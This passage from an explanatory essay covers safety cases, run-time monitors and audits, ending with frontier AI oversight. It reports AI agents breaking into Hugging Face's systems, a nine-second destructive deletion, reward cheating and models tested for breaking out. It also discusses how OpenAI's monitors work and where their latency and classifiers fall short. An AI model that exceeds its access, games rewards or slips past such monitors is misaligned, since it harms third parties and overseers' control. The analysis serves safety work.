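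| If its power or computer fails, it brakes | Springs apply the brakes unless a working computer holds them off |
| The district's pavements are like the test track | A survey of every street in July |

The calculation in the second row uses the robot's speed v, its reaction time t and its deceleration a. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 0.4 + 0.67, or about 1.07 metres. The rule of three covers the first row, and the case looks sound.

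But the survey took place in July, and in November wet leaves cover some pavements. If the robot decelerates at only 1 metre per second squared on leaves, it needs 2.4 metres to stop, which is further than it can be sure of seeing a person. Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because the conclusion no longer follows even though every test result is still correct. The company could limit the robot to 1.5 metres a second, which would cut its stopping distance on leaves to about 1.4 metres.

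The repaired case still covers only collisions. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on a kerb ramp and left her stuck in the road. The robot had not touched her, so its behaviour would have counted as a success under such a case.

UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, is meant to make such omissions less likely. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology or a minimum number of test miles. It contains long lists of hazards and situations, from sensor faults to the behaviour of people nearby, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An assessor independent of the development team must review the case.

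UL 4600 also requires the company to keep checking its claims once the vehicles are in service. The delivery robot's company might count how often the robot detects somebody from less than 2 metres away. If that happens regularly, the first of its smaller claims is false, even if nobody has been hurt. Similarly, a claim that Waymo's cars stay out of closed lanes would have failed well before California banned them from its freeways.

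The main weakness of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

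*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, reported that almost everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case came to be treated as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that it did not disclose this when it presented the work to the ministry. The safety case listed the danger of fire in that part of the aircraft but rated fuel leaks as improbable, although the fleet's records showed that they were common. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, failed to challenge the work properly.

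Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, because he concluded that a careful one would have prevented the fire, but he proposed calling them "risk cases" and keeping them short enough for people to use. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, has suggested going further and having analysts try to show that a system is unsafe. If the delivery company paid someone to find a street where its robot could not stop in time, that person would have a reason to check again in November.

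### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is meant to keep a system safe even though its complex component may be wrong. In the 1990s Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple monitor checks the system's state at short intervals. If the monitor detects that waiting for the next check could be dangerous, a simple fallback controller takes over. Engineers verify the monitor, the fallback and the switching mechanism, but not the complex controller.

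For the delivery robot, the fallback is to brake. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every Δ seconds, it must apply the brakes whenever that distance is no more than

v(t + Δ) + v²/(2a),

where v is now the robot's top speed. With a check every tenth of a second on dry pavement, the limit is about 1.27 metres. If the obstacle is further away than this, the robot can travel at full speed until the next check and still have room to stop. If it is not, the monitor brakes now, and the previous check has already ensured that there is enough room. As long as the robot starts far enough away, it therefore never hits a stationary obstacle.

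This proof makes no assumptions about how the robot chooses its route, so the company can replace the route-planning AI model every week without revising the proof. Tests of the old model, by contrast, would provide little evidence about the new one. The proof does depend on the distance sensor, the brakes and the obstacle being there when the monitor checks, so it doesn't cover a person who steps out from a doorway half a metre ahead.

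The US Air Force has used the same idea with the pilot as the complex component that nobody can verify. Since 2014 it has fitted F-16 fighters with Auto GCAS, an automatic fallback that supervises the pilot by constantly calculating whether the aircraft could still pull up in time to clear the ground. At the last chance to do so, the system rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

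The method needs a fallback that leads to a safe state and a danger condition that a simple program can check, such as distance to an obstacle or height above the ground. "Driving into a closed lane" is much harder to check because a monitor would have to recognise the closure, the task that Waymo's software got wrong. A monitor that used the same neural network as the car would probably miss the same closures, another common-cause failure. Designers can make the monitor more cautious, but it will then stop the machine needlessly more often. Uber delayed its car's automatic braking because it feared false alarms.

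A monitor also protects only against dangers that its designers thought of. Auto GCAS avoids the ground but not other aircraft, and a braking monitor on a delivery robot would not help a wheelchair user whose path the robot was blocking. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris that had to meet 20 written requirements. Its monitors detected faults both in simulation and on a physical test rig. This is useful evidence about those faults, but the researchers had chosen and introduced them. The requirements had seemed to hold in simulation, but the physical tests also exposed hardware limits that the simulation had not shown.

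### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should be able to explain why they think a model is safe enough to develop or release. OpenAI moved towards this in 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July evaluation.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

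The guidelines combine all three older methods. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists duties such as checking that training tasks do not reward cheating, keeping records that an agent cannot alter, and attacking the company's own isolated test environments to find gaps. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the reviewers of the safety case would include the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any reviewer could veto the training run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

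The vetoes let people who doubt a safety case act on their doubts. But all these reviewers work for the company that wants the model, and the Nimrod case shows that even an outside reviewer may not look hard enough. The guidelines cover only training, so they do not settle whether a customer can let the finished agent use its accounts unsupervised.

By November OpenAI was also applying some of this to later stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. The company does not yet rely fully on a model's training to prevent harm. During research it also isolates models from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

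Models can behave in ways that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company let some employees use for long tasks. It failed in new ways that the tests run before this internal release had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. A safety case that relied on the original tests would have missed these failures. Learning this way is reasonable when employees are watching and the damage is small, but each new test covers a failure that has already happened.

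OpenAI's monitoring resembles run-time assurance, with some important differences. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Its staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation required for the activity it covers.

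An hour may be soon enough to stop an agent slowly breaking into another company's network, but it is too long for a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. The classifiers also have to recognise "unauthorised" or "destructive" behaviour, which no formula defines as exactly as distance to an obstacle. OpenAI can measure how often the classifiers catch planted examples, but nobody can verify them the way engineers can verify a braking rule.

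On 1 December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models passed set levels of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own scores, and the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. Perplexity also does not directly measure the harm a model could do, whereas aviation bases its levels on what a failure would do to the passengers.

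### Audits required by law

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. California and New York also make developers publish their safety plans, but neither state requires an independent check that developers follow them.

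The audits apply to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and they begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Companies must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Publicity may matter more than the fine, since $3 million is only about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

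According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. They must judge whether the company substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. Akerman, another law firm, loosely compares this approach to securities law, because a company must describe its precautions honestly and the public can draw its own conclusions, without the state deciding which models are good or bad.

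This makes the Illinois audit closer to DO-178C than to a safety case. It is weaker than DO-178C in that RTCA wrote one set of objectives for every developer of aircraft software, whereas each AI developer writes its own safety framework. A company that made modest promises could pass more easily than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short. The audit can still be valuable, because a company that ignores its own rules probably can't be trusted with more ambitious ones. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns human oversight instead.

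Auditors also lack good ways to measure risk. *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 AI specialists, lists precise and repeatable risk measurement as an open problem. When researchers test a model's values, small changes in the test's design can greatly change the results. Auditors would need secure facilities where they could examine a model thoroughly without exposing it to theft. The agenda's contributors hoped that competing developers would cooperate on safety standards, as Boeing and Airbus do.

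### The claims that today's evidence can support

Run-time assurance can support the strongest claims about an AI agent, provided the claims are narrow. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices only through a small program that rejects any supplier not on an approved list and holds any payment that would take the day's total above $10,000. Engineers can verify the program, and leaving a payment in a queue is usually safe. If the agent has no other route to the bank and cannot alter the list, the company can claim that it will lose no more than $10,000 a day through the agent's payments, even after it changes the model.

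The claim that the agent pays the right amounts still depends on testing each new model on real invoices. A safety case could combine the two claims and state their assumptions, for example that nobody has tricked an employee into adding a false supplier to the list. The company could then reasonably let the agent pay invoices unsupervised, if it can afford the remaining errors.

Nobody can yet make a comparable case for an agent that may do almost anything on a company's computers. The developer would have to divide "the agent will not do serious harm" into smaller claims, and no one knows how to show that such a list is complete. Farrell and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 workshop, describe the assurance of autonomous machines in general as unresolved. The obstacles they name include unpredictable surroundings and components whose workings nobody can inspect. Methods that reason with explicit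 rules are easier to verify, but machine learning usually handles large problems better, so developers who choose it often give up some of the evidence they would need to let the system run unsupervised.
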